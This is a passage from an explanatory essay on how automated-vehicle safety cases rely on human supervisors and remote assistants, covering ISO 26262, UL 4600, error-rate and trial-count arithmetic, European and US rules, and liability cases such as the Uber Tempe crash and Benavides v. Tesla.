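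Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's cars had committed about two dozen there by then. But human drivers also meet far more school buses, and Peña gave no rate per encounter for either group. He may be right, but it would still be worth knowing why a car that had correctly stopped then drove on.

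### How many wrong answers get through?

An invented example shows how such errors add up. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. Suppose that they send one request for every 100 miles, that assistants get one answer in 1,000 wrong, and that the cars reject 90 percent of the wrong answers:

- 4,000,000 ÷ 100 = 40,000 requests a week
- 40,000 ÷ 1,000 = 40 wrong answers
- 40 × (1 − 0.9) = 4 wrong answers that a car follows

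Even with a very good assistant, who is right 99.9 percent of the time, and a decent check, which stops nine errors in ten, the fleet would follow about 200 wrong answers a year. If it grew to five times its size and nothing else changed, it would follow about 1,000.

Only the mileage has been published. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars send requests, how often its assistants are wrong or how often the cars reject a wrong answer, and the result is very sensitive to all three. With one request every ten miles, the cars would follow 40 wrong answers a week. If they rejected 99 percent of wrong answers instead of 90 percent, the original estimate of 4 a week would fall to 0.4, or about 20 a year.

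The 90 percent figure could also be misleading even if it were accurate. Suppose 36 of the 40 wrong answers are paths with something in the way and 4 are misread signals. A car that rejected all 36 blocked paths and accepted all 4 misread signals would have a 90 percent rejection rate but no protection against the kind of mistake that happened in Austin. A company that wants credit for this check should therefore report the rate separately for each kind of question.

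Most wrong answers that a car follows won't hurt anyone. Four wrong answers a week over 4 million miles is one per million miles. If one in 100 of them injured someone, they would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles to the fleet's 0.67, which is too small an increase to detect in Waymo's crash statistics. So Waymo's good record is evidence that wrong answers rarely lead to injuries at present, but it can't show that wrong answers are rare.

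Waymo may already have estimates for all three missing numbers. According to its letter, it tracks requests by city and time of day, checks samples of its assistants' work for correctness, and tests each software release to confirm that its cars refuse unsafe paths. Publishing those estimates, or at least showing them to a regulator, would better support the claim that the cars don't depend on their assistants than describing the assistants' work as advice does.

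## How a safety case can count on a human

Even if Waymo published its assistants' error rates, a reviewer would still need an argument connecting those rates to the risk on the road. The argument would have to state what the car relies on the assistant for, how long the car can wait for an answer, and what happens if the answer is wrong. Car engineers have long made such arguments, because an ordinary car relies on its driver to cope with many of its faults.

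### Controllability, or credit for the driver

Engineers use the international standard ISO 26262 to manage faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. For each hazard that a fault could create, they rate severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters) and controllability. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes controllability as the ability of the driver, or of others at risk, to act in time to reduce the harm.

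The ratings for controllability run from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. In the standard's guidance, C1 means that at least 99 percent of drivers would avoid the harm, and C2 at least 90 percent. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) states that engineers should assume an average driver who is in a suitable condition and has standard training.

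The three ratings give the hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the parts involved. You can work out the level by adding the ratings. Severity goes up to 3 and exposure up to 4, so the highest possible sum is 10, which means ASIL D, the strictest level. A sum of 9 means ASIL C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A hazard with a lower sum, or with a zero for any rating, gets no ASIL.

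Suppose a fault removes the power assistance from a car's brakes at motorway speed. The driver can still stop by pressing the pedal much harder, so engineers rate the hazard 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 1 for controllability. The sum is 8, or ASIL B. If a company puts the same brakes in a robotaxi, there is no driver to press the pedal. Controllability becomes 3, which raises the sum to 10, or ASIL D.

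The 2018 paper predicts that controllability will generally be C3 from level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to drive, for example if they are blind or never learned. That reason applies better to a robotaxi passenger than to a fallback-ready user, who must be qualified to drive. But a fallback-ready user may be reading email, so a fault that leaves only a second or two to respond would probably be C3 for them too.

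At level 2, engineers do count on the driver in the safety case. Reusing the controllability rating from an ordinary car is risky, though, because engineers based that rating on an average driver who is driving, and a supervising driver may have stopped paying attention. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022), a doctoral thesis that drew on a workshop with practitioners, lists the need to re-examine controllability among the problems that arise when a person and a machine share control.

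The equipment that keeps the driver involved can also fail. In a 2018 hazard analysis of lane-centring systems, NHTSA listed improper transfer of control as a separate hazard. This includes cases where the system gives the driver too little time, doesn't switch off when asked, or leaves the driver confused about who is steering. NHTSA also found 20 possible malfunctions in the three functions that monitor the driver's engagement, switch the system off when that engagement lapses, and alert the driver. Thirteen of these could lead to a hazard, though the analysis doesn't show how often any of them happens. An engineer who relies on an alerted driver in a safety case therefore also has to show that the alert works.

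### What the missing driver used to do

Removing the driver affects parts of the car that have nothing to do with automation. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* points out that a company building on an existing car will have to re-analyse its older parts, because they must now meet stricter requirements than they were designed for. The car also needs enough redundancy that no single fault can stop it from reaching a minimal risk condition. The re-analysis and the redundancy both make the vehicle more expensive.

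The company may not even know what the original designers expected of the driver. In *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) list, partly from their own experience, some of the ways drivers respond to faults. Drivers control a car after a tyre bursts, find their way to the roadside by starlight when the headlights fail, work out a path when debris has smashed the windscreen, and try to cope with an engine that accelerates by itself. If the original safety analysis relied on any of this, the automation must be able to do it too, or the company needs a different argument.

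A company that fits its software to another company's cars, as Uber did with its Volvos, may have no access to that analysis. Koopman, Kane and Black recommend that it systematically examine the vehicle's components for malfunctions the automation would have to handle, and treat every defect reported on similar production cars as possible in its own. The second recommendation is more convincing because nobody can dismiss a fault as far-fetched once it has occurred. Their examples include a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction of travel.

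The standard's definition still allows for other people at risk to avoid the harm, as when a pedestrian steps back from a robotaxi that fails to stop. Engineers can legitimately consider this, but a company that relied on it heavily would be shifting work to people who never agreed to do it, like the road crews whose closures the Waymos entered.

### UL 4600 and the case for a safety driver

ISO 26262 covers faults, but a car may drive into a closed lane without having a fault. Every part may be working as designed while the software fails to recognise the cones. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind. UL 4600 applies to the safety case as a whole.

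UL 4600 first appeared in 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. It is meant for vehicles that nobody supervises, so a company can't use it to blame a driver. The company's safety case has to cover everyone whose behaviour affects the risk, including passengers, other road users, maintenance crews and remote staff. If the company counts on any of them to reduce a risk, it has to justify that with evidence.

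Loba and colleagues note that UL 4600 gives neither a process nor requirements for building the argument, so two companies could both try to meet the standard while relying on their remote assistants in quite different ways.

The order of work also matters. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) reports that many carmakers still write the safety argument last. It cites a criticism that ISO 26262 is easily read as calling for this, whereas a company can follow UL 4600 by building the product around the safety case from the start. A team that gathers its evidence first will tend to build its argument around whatever evidence it has. A carmaker with billions of supervised miles is in this position, and would do better to write down the claim "the car is safe with nobody watching" and then ask whether those miles support it.

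For road tests with a safety driver, Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose an argument with three main claims:

- The safety driver is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
- The safety driver manages the failure adequately.
- The software fails in a way that a person can effectively supervise.

Their combined failure rate includes the same product, *a*(1 − *q*), as the earlier formula. The third claim is unusual because it makes the supervisor's success depend partly on the software, whose failures must be rare and also follow a pattern that suits a human supervisor. Koopman and Osyk worry most about the middle stage, when failures are still dangerous but too rare to hold anyone's attention. They argue that the company should tighten supervision during this stage rather than relax it as the software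 improves.

Uber's programme in Tempe would have failed the first claim, and probably the third, because even an attentive person could not have known that the one-second braking delay had begun. Uber's closed-track training is relevant evidence for the second claim, although trainees on a test track know that something is about to step out. Uber also removed the second employee from each car, which is the kind of relaxation that Koopman and Osyk warn against.

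They suggest that a similar analysis could apply to advanced driver-assistance cars on sale to the public. The claims would be harder to support for those cars. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman says that the key to level 2 safety is whether the supervisor can effectively intervene, and adds that drivers who think their car is more automated than it is may not see why they must keep watching.

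### An argument in four claims

A fallback-ready user or a remote assistant needs a different argument, since neither is watching the road. It might look like this, with *T* standing for a stated number of seconds:

**Top claim:** when the vehicle meets a situation that it can't handle alone, the remaining risk is acceptable.

1. The vehicle stays safe for *T* seconds without help.
2. It recognises that it needs help while those *T* seconds are still available.
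3. The person responds correctly within *T* seconds.
4. If the person responds late, wrongly or not at all, the situation still ends safely.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and most have a known counterexample:

| Claim | Evidence | A case that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe for *T* seconds | Tests that disable sensors, computers or the data link at the worst points on the route | A lorry that brakes suddenly on a fast road in order to ask for help |
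| 2. Recognises the need | Unfamiliar hazards on a track; a search of recordings for moments when the vehicle should have asked | The Waymos that drove into closed lanes |
| 3. Correct response in time | Unannounced trials with the people who will do the job, reporting the slowest responses and the errors | The assistant in Michigan who answered "No" about the school bus |
| 4. A failed response ends safely | Trials in which nobody answers, and others in which someone deliberately sends a wrong answer | The Waymo that passed the bus after that answer |

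*T* is about ten seconds for a level 3 car under the UN rule, and could be minutes for a robotaxi waiting behind a parked van. For a supervising driver it may be 1.4 seconds. That driver must notice the problem unprompted, so the second claim has to be about the person.

Some invented numbers show how the claims work together. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 situations that it can't handle alone. It recognises 95 percent of them in time, the person responds correctly in 98 percent of those, and when the person fails, the vehicle still stops safely nine times in ten. If every unrecognised situation ends dangerously:

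- unrecognised: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
- recognised, but the person fails: 950 × 0.02 = 19
- of those 19, the stop also fails: 19 × 0.1 ≈ 2

That makes 52 dangerous outcomes. If the person never made a mistake, there would still be 50. If the vehicle recognised 99 percent of the situations instead, there would be about 12.

The calculation favours the fourth claim because it treats all 19 human failures alike. The vehicle can detect that nobody has answered and stop, but it carries on after a wrong answer that it has no way to check. If 10 of the 19 failures are uncheckable wrong answers, the total rises from 52 to about 61. The evidence for the fourth claim therefore has to cover wrong answers as well as missing ones.

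The fourth claim also can't depend on the data link, since Brettin and colleagues think it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. Their remedy requires the company to prove something about a machine it controls and can test, rather than about a mobile phone network. They add that a stop made without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it happens to end well.

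*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure that ability. Several of the researchers work for Torc Robotics, a developer of driverless trucks. The proposal would replace ISO 26262's credit for a driver's reaction with credit for the vehicle's success in handing over to its own fallback system. It would record how long the vehicle takes to detect the fault, begin its manoeuvre and stop, as well as where it stops and how often it succeeds.

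Shinde and colleagues also distinguish what a system is designed to do from what the evidence supports in a particular place. A truck's backup system might be designed to pull onto the shoulder after a sensor fails, but on a bridge with no shoulder, it can only stop in its lane. They would rate it a class lower there, and the company would have to qualify its claim, test further, or keep the truck off such bridges.

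They don't accept a success rate on its own, either. If a truck stops safely in 20 tests out of 20, its true success rate could still be as low as 86 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. After 60 out of 60, the lower limit is 95 percent. They want companies to report that limit together with the number of tests and the conditions. This is sensible, but they leave the pass marks to be set for each type of vehicle and place, so a company could still choose an easy one.

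### How many trials would it take?

The third claim depends on people, who are harder to test than brakes. Suppose a machine has one dangerous failure per million miles and the target is one per 100 million, a little under half the rate at which people were involved in fatal crashes in the cities that the insurers' institute studied. The human backup must then catch at least 99 percent of the machine's failures.

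If the true catch rate were exactly 99 percent, the chance of catching *n* failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. A company can therefore claim a catch rate of at least 99 percent, with 95 percent confidence, after 299 independent trials without a miss. A company that allows one miss needs 473 trials.

To have a reasonable chance of proving 99 percent, the company needs a backup who catches a good deal more than that. People who catch exactly 99 percent have only a one in 20 chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss, while people who catch 99.9 percent get through about three times in four.

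The same calculation for a worse and a better machine, with the same target:

| Machine's dangerous failures per million miles | Catch rate needed | Trials without a miss | Miles needed to meet that many failures in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 2,995 | About 300 million |
| 1 | 99% | 299 | 299 million |
| 0.1 | 90% | 29 | 290 million |

The last column hardly changes. If a company waits for failures to occur naturally, it needs about 300 million miles whichever machine it has, which is more than Waymo's whole driverless record to June 2026. Proving the target directly, without estimating the catch rate, would take just as many crash-free miles. Splitting the problem into a machine and a backup therefore saves effort only if the company can stage the failures. Waiting would also be dangerous, since every miss could kill someone.

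Staged failures are hard to run as independent trials. If ten safety drivers each face 30 failures, the company has 300 trials, but by the thirtieth, a driver is expecting a failure. One driver prone to daydreaming could also account for all the misses, and a sample of ten may not include such a person. The cleanest design would surprise 299 different people once each. If each person first had to sit through 20 uneventful hours, so that their attention had time to fade, the trials would take nearly 6,000 hours of driving.

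The other is realism. A foam dummy on a closed track is safe to hit, and the person in the seat knows it. A simulator allows more dangerous scenes, but nobody in it can get hurt. A company could make its software misbehave on a public road, with a second person ready to brake, but that would expose other road users to a hazard the company created. The staged failures also need to resemble the machine's real ones, because a catch rate measured in good light can be badly wrong for a machine that fails in glare, as the low sun example showed.

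Remote assistants are far easier to test. A company could do it inexpensively by mixing recorded scenes, for which it knows the right answer, into the queue of real requests. The assistant would see an ordinary question, and no vehicle would act on the reply. Airport security services similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that their staff examine. A busy control room could fairly quickly collect 299 trials for each type of question, including questions about school buses. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" for situations that the software can't manage, provided the industry gets serious about how effective it is.

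Even a perfect result would support only the third claim. The 99 percent requirement depends on the machine having no more than one dangerous failure per million miles. If it has two, the backup has to catch 99.5 percent of them, and 299 trials are no longer enough to show that it does.

### What Waymo and Aurora publish

Aurora and Waymo have made different parts of their safety arguments public. Aurora has published the structure of its argument but not the evidence. It requires a truck to stay safe when no remote assistant replies, which corresponds to the first and fourth claims of the four-part argument, but Interiano's letter to Senator Markey contains no test results for either claim. Aurora records every remote session, and its safety staff must analyse any crash during a session, so it should be gathering evidence on the third claim.

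Outsiders can read the claims in Aurora's safety case but have little basis for believing them. Waymo publishes more about its methods and results. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), it argued that no single method can establish safety and that it needs simulation, closed-course tests and public roads together. It published its approach to building a safety case in 2023, and it regularly updates its crash figures. Outsiders can check how Waymo's cars have performed, but they can't trace which claims in its safety case depend on the remote staff.

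In 2025 Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit its safety case programme and its remote assistance. Waymo calls itself the first autonomous driving company to complete independent audits of both. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed the policies for creating claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. They found that the programme adhered to the AVSC's guidance on assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. For remote assistance, they examined training and working practices, spent several days on site, and found that Waymo followed the AVSC's guidance on that too.

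These checks are useful because an outsider who interviews the staff may notice if a company with a poor process has forgotten a hazard or lost track of a failed test. But Waymo's account mentions no vehicle tests, crash analysis or measurement of how often assistants give wrong answers. Loba and colleagues distinguish arguments about the product from arguments about the process that produced it and arguments that the company has followed a standard. The audits, as Waymo describes them, support the last two, but a company can follow an excellent process and still reach a wrong conclusion about its cars.

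The choice of standard also limits what the remote assistance audit could find. The AVSC is an industry group, and Interiano writes that Aurora "led the charge" for its definitions of remote assistance. Under that guidance, an assistant can't perform safety-critical functions. An auditor who checks whether a company follows the guidance has no reason to ask whether that premise is true. In January 2026, after the audits, an assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The auditors may still have done their work well, but a reviewer would want the error rate as well as the certificate, because a programme can follow every recommended practice and still employ people who sometimes make mistakes.

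In the same announcement, Waymo says that its software "does not rely solely on" what an assistant tells it. This rules out only complete reliance, so a safety case would have to state how far the software relies on the assistant for each kind of question.

### Whether the rules let safety depend on a person

Europe requires official approval of an automated vehicle before anyone can sell it, and Loba and colleagues report that a manufacturer needs a safety argument to get it. The rules differ in what they let a person do:

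| Rules | What may depend on a person | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, for level 3 lane keeping | Taking over after a request, though the car must stop itself if nobody does | In force; now covers speeds up to 130 km/h, up from 60 |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | Confirming that a stopped vehicle can move again | In force |
| German rules | Approving or suggesting a manoeuvre after a stop, and driving if necessary | In force |
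| Swiss rules | Approving a manoeuvre after a stop | In force |
| California's permits | Supervising, in vehicles without permission to run driverless | In force; Waymo's freeway ban of November 2026 has no end date |
| US federal rules | No approval before sale, so the manufacturer decides | Self-certification continues |

The UN regulation, with its ten-second wait and automatic stop, comes closest to the four-part argument. The person's response matters, but the design has to keep the car safe without it. A failure that the car doesn't recognise can still make the arrangement unsafe, because the ten-second wait never starts. The wider UN rules for level 3 and level 4 cars take effect in 2027.

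In the EU, a fully automated vehicle makes an emergency stop by itself, and people have a role only afterwards. According to *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), the vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a person on board or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, the vehicle needs cameras that show the operator what is happening inside and around it.

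Germany and Switzerland are more specific. In both countries, the operator checks the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes for rejoining traffic and can accept it or choose another. In Germany, the operator must also suggest an alternative if the vehicle asks for one, and may have to switch off the automation and carry out the manoeuvre. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a vehicle that can't move itself.

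These rules keep the remote operator out of the last two seconds before a crash, when people perform worst. The operator instead makes a slower decision, which is easier but can still go wrong. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might stop, from flash ice to a passenger interfering with it. The operator has to find out which one applies, make sure it's over, and decide whether staying put is more dangerous than moving off. The operator may have been idle until that moment and may be looking after several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin think errors are "rather likely", though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. They base this on an analysis of the task, not a count of operators' mistakes, but the school bus case in Austin supports them, because the assistant there made a mistake even though the car was stationary and there was time to look.

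The rules also give little guidance on what a good decision would be. The EU leaves the operating procedure to the manufacturer's manual, and Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements in European, German, Swiss or American rules for moving from a stop back into traffic. The EU text appears to let a vehicle resume on the basis of its own checks, while ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires human involvement first. A manufacturer that follows the ISO standard therefore has to include a human in its safety case, even if it believes the machine would decide better.

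NHTSA has the main federal responsibility for overseeing automated vehicles in the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Manufacturers certify their own cars and may choose to publish a safety report. The federal government does not have to examine whether a car's safety depends on a supervising driver who pays attention or a remote assistant who answers correctly before the car goes on sale. Safety groups want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy the technology.

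California decides which companies may operate cars without a person aboard. Its order against Waymo demands evidence about what the cars themselves can detect and respond to, so Waymo couldn't satisfy it by hiring more remote assistants.

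## Who answers when the human backup fails?

California's order concerns what Waymo's cars can do, but after a crash, people also want to know who should answer for it. A company therefore has two reasons to keep a human in or near an automated vehicle. The person may prevent harm, and can be held responsible if harm occurs. An identifiable person with a duty to prevent crashes can be blamed for one even if they lacked the attention or time to prevent it.

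*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a 2015 Tesla proposal that would have required the driver to approve an automated lane change by working the indicator. This gives the car a useful second check if the driver looks in the mirror first. But a driver who flicks the indicator out of habit catches no bad lane changes, and may still have to answer for approving one if there was a motorcycle in the next lane.

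### The moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. The nose rose so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this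 aircraft. French investigators listed training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

Elish also points out that when regulators certify an autopilot, they count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot's failure is recorded. The same could happen with a level 3 car if its maker had to show only that the car sent a takeover request in time. The UN rule avoids this by also requiring the car to stop itself.

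The pilots of Flight 447 had more than four minutes to respond, and Elish accepts that they should at first have had the knowledge and time to recover. She also thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be held accountable to society in the same way. She examines how the public assigns blame and leaves legal liability aside.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the story became public only after months of investigation. Elish expects crumple zones to form when an accident becomes famous immediately, before investigators have explained it. The Tempe crash fits this pattern well. Within days, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault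 but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The first official account of the software's failures came two months after the crash.

### A duty needs a real chance to fulfil it

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask when the law may fairly impose a "duty to intervene", which would require users to watch the road and prevent the car's accidents. They first argue that if automated cars reduced accidents by 15 percent and attentive users reduced deaths by another 15 percent, users would seem morally obliged to watch, even though they could no longer nap or ride home drunk. But the duty would cover only dangers that users could reasonably be expected to foresee and react to in time.

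Users of automated cars probably won't be able to keep watching for accidents for long. Cars in Germany had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If an automated car had one every 2 million kilometres, someone who covers 20,000 kilometres a year would be watching for an event that happens about once a century.

If people typically can't intervene in time, a state that convicts someone of fatal inattention tells the public something false about that person. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this a form of defamation. They therefore accept a duty to intervene only temporarily, while human supervision still reduces accidents.

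A duty to supervise can reduce accidents overall and still be unfair to some of the drivers who fail at it. Suppose supervising drivers prevent three in ten of the crashes the vehicle would otherwise have. The duty saves lives, but some drivers in the other seven may have had no real chance to intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would excuse those drivers too, so a court has to examine the particular crash as well as how drivers perform on average.

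A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who gets two seconds' warning of a stationary lorry is 60 metres away when the alert sounds. Braking hard takes about 56 metres, which leaves roughly an eighth of a second to react. Nobody can react that fast, so a duty to stop in time would be unfair. But a driver who reacts within a second could still slow the car to about 20 metres per second before the impact, so it would be fair to expect an alert driver to brake and make the crash less severe. At 25 mph, the same warning leaves about 1.3 seconds to react, which is probably enough for a driver watching the road but not for one reading email.

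Responsibility also depends on what the person was supposed to be doing before the alert. A fallback-ready user is allowed to look away, so their duty to act usually starts with the warning. A supervising driver has a duty to watch from the start of the trip, so a late alert excuses them only if they were watching and still couldn't have acted in time.

But the duty to watch has to pass the same test. It is fair to blame a supervising driver for using a phone, since anyone can leave one in a bag. Blaming a driver whose mind drifts is much less fair, because nobody can promise to stay attentive through the second hour of an uneventful drive.

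### The prosecution of the Tempe safety driver

Prosecutors in Arizona first considered whether to charge Uber. Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the case to Yavapai County because it had once joined Uber in a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but she didn't explain why.

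Polk wanted the police to investigate the safety driver further. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that she recommended having an expert work out what a person in that seat would or should have seen, given the speed and the lighting. This was the right question, because the answer shows whether the safety driver had a real chance to react. The NTSB later concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to Elaine Herzberg.

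Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. They said she had been looking at a work phone, on a messaging program that Uber's employees used, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB, however, had found that her personal phone distracted her. If her lawyers were right, part of her job took her eyes off the road, and Uber would deserve more of the blame.

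They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

Endangerment seems a fair description of what she did, and she wasn't simply taking the blame for the software. The offence concerns putting someone at risk, which she could have avoided by watching the road, however badly the software behaved in the last second.

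The decision not to charge Uber with a crime is harder to defend. The company knew that some of its safety drivers used phones but rarely checked on them. It settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor barred it from further testing in the state. Because Polk didn't explain her decision, outsiders can't tell whether she thought Uber had committed no crime or only that she couldn't prove one.

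Owners can face prosecution too. A Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people in another car. In 2022 prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of someone using a partially automated driving system.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide the fault between a driver and a company. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that on 25 April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S, which had Autopilot, through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car struck an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

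In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

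Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Angulo and the estate reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that defects contributed and that McGee misunderstood how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

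Several outside groups support Tesla's appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing the company when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On the jury's figures, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict.

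Tesla is right that McGee had a real chance to prevent this crash by leaving the phone where it was, and the jury's division of fault seems to allow for that. But his recklessness doesn't by itself clear the company, because a maker of level 2 cars relies on owners to watch the road and can foresee that some will stop. The company can share the fault if its design makes drivers more likely to look away or does too little to stop them.

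The 33 percent is the jury's judgment about fault. It doesn't measure how much Autopilot added to the risk, and an engineer couldn't use it to estimate how often owners catch the system's mistakes.

### The UK's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible before crashes happen. It creates a role called the user-in-charge, roughly a fallback-ready user, for a person who sits where they could take control while an authorised car drives itself. While the self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge is immune from offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The company responsible for the system answers to the regulator for those instead, and the regulator can fine it or suspend its authorisation. The user keeps duties unrelated to how the car drives, such as having insurance.

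If the car can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request, and the user has a set period to take control. The immunity ends when that period runs out, so a user who ignores the demand can then be liable as the driver.

This is fair if the period is long enough. The requirements for authorising a car are supposed to ensure that it is, and that the car can deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Most people could take over within ten seconds. If the period were two seconds, the user in the lorry example would become legally responsible just as the car hit the lorry. If the car never detects the lorry, it issues no demand and the user stays immune, which is right because the law allowed them to look away.

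Liability is harder to judge in the seconds after a successful takeover. The user loses the immunity as soon as they take control, but their steering can stay unsteady for some time. If the car drifts into the next lane five seconds later, a court will have to decide how well it can expect anyone to drive so soon.

An injured person doesn't have to wait for fault to be settled. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the people the car injures and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin favour a similar approach, in which users of automated cars share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. They reason that all users took the same risk and the one whose car crashed was merely unlucky. The British government says it aims to have the 2024 Act fully in operation in the second half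 of 2027.

### Are remote assistants accountable?

In February 2026, a Tesla robotaxi with nobody at the wheel drove into a construction zone in Austin and got stuck. The passenger called a support worker, who said she could see the problem. The car spent about four minutes reversing and edging forward while heavy machinery operators made room for it. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Yoshida objects that the public doesn't know who was driving during those minutes.

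Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, argues that companies could end up with nobody accountable for such a person's mistakes, simply by calling them an "assistant". He imagines a shuttle that steers itself along a fixed path, so that its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. The driver accelerates at a red light and hits someone, and is clearly responsible. Koopman then changes the arrangement a little at a time:

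1. The driver moves to a remote operations centre, with a video feed and the same controls.
2. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
3. The software obeys most lights by itself, and the remote driver supervises it.
4. The software becomes good enough to run alone, and contacts a person only when it can't tell what colour a light is.
5. The person's answer passes through machine-learning software before the shuttle moves.
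6. The company changes the job title to "remote assistant" and alters nothing else.

In every version, a person who presses "go" at a red light can send the shuttle into the junction. Koopman sees no obvious point at which that person stops being a driver, other than when the company starts saying they are not one.

The job title matters because of how American law compensates victims. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that a person failed to take reasonable care, and an employer generally has to pay for its employees' carelessness at work. If no person was driving, the victim may have to prove that the product was defective, which can require experts to reverse engineer the software. In Yoshida's *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Koopman describes such cases as much more expensive and harder to win. If the assistant made the mistake, the product may not have a defect.

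Under the test Koopman applies to his shuttle, the person is, in effect, accountable if their mistake contributed to the harm and a reasonable person, with suitable training and working equipment, wouldn't have made it. This accountability need not be criminal. Yoshida compares it to a child breaking a neighbour's window by accident, where nobody goes to jail but the neighbour can expect someone to pay.

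Koopman also assumes that the company hasn't put the person in a "no-win situation". The test needs this condition, which is close to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's, because otherwise a badly paid assistant with a blurred image and a timer running could become the next crumple zone. In the Austin school bus case, the assistant who wrongly answered "No" would have made an avoidable mistake if the images clearly showed the flashing lights and stop arms. If they didn't, the fault would lie mainly with the company that supplied the images.

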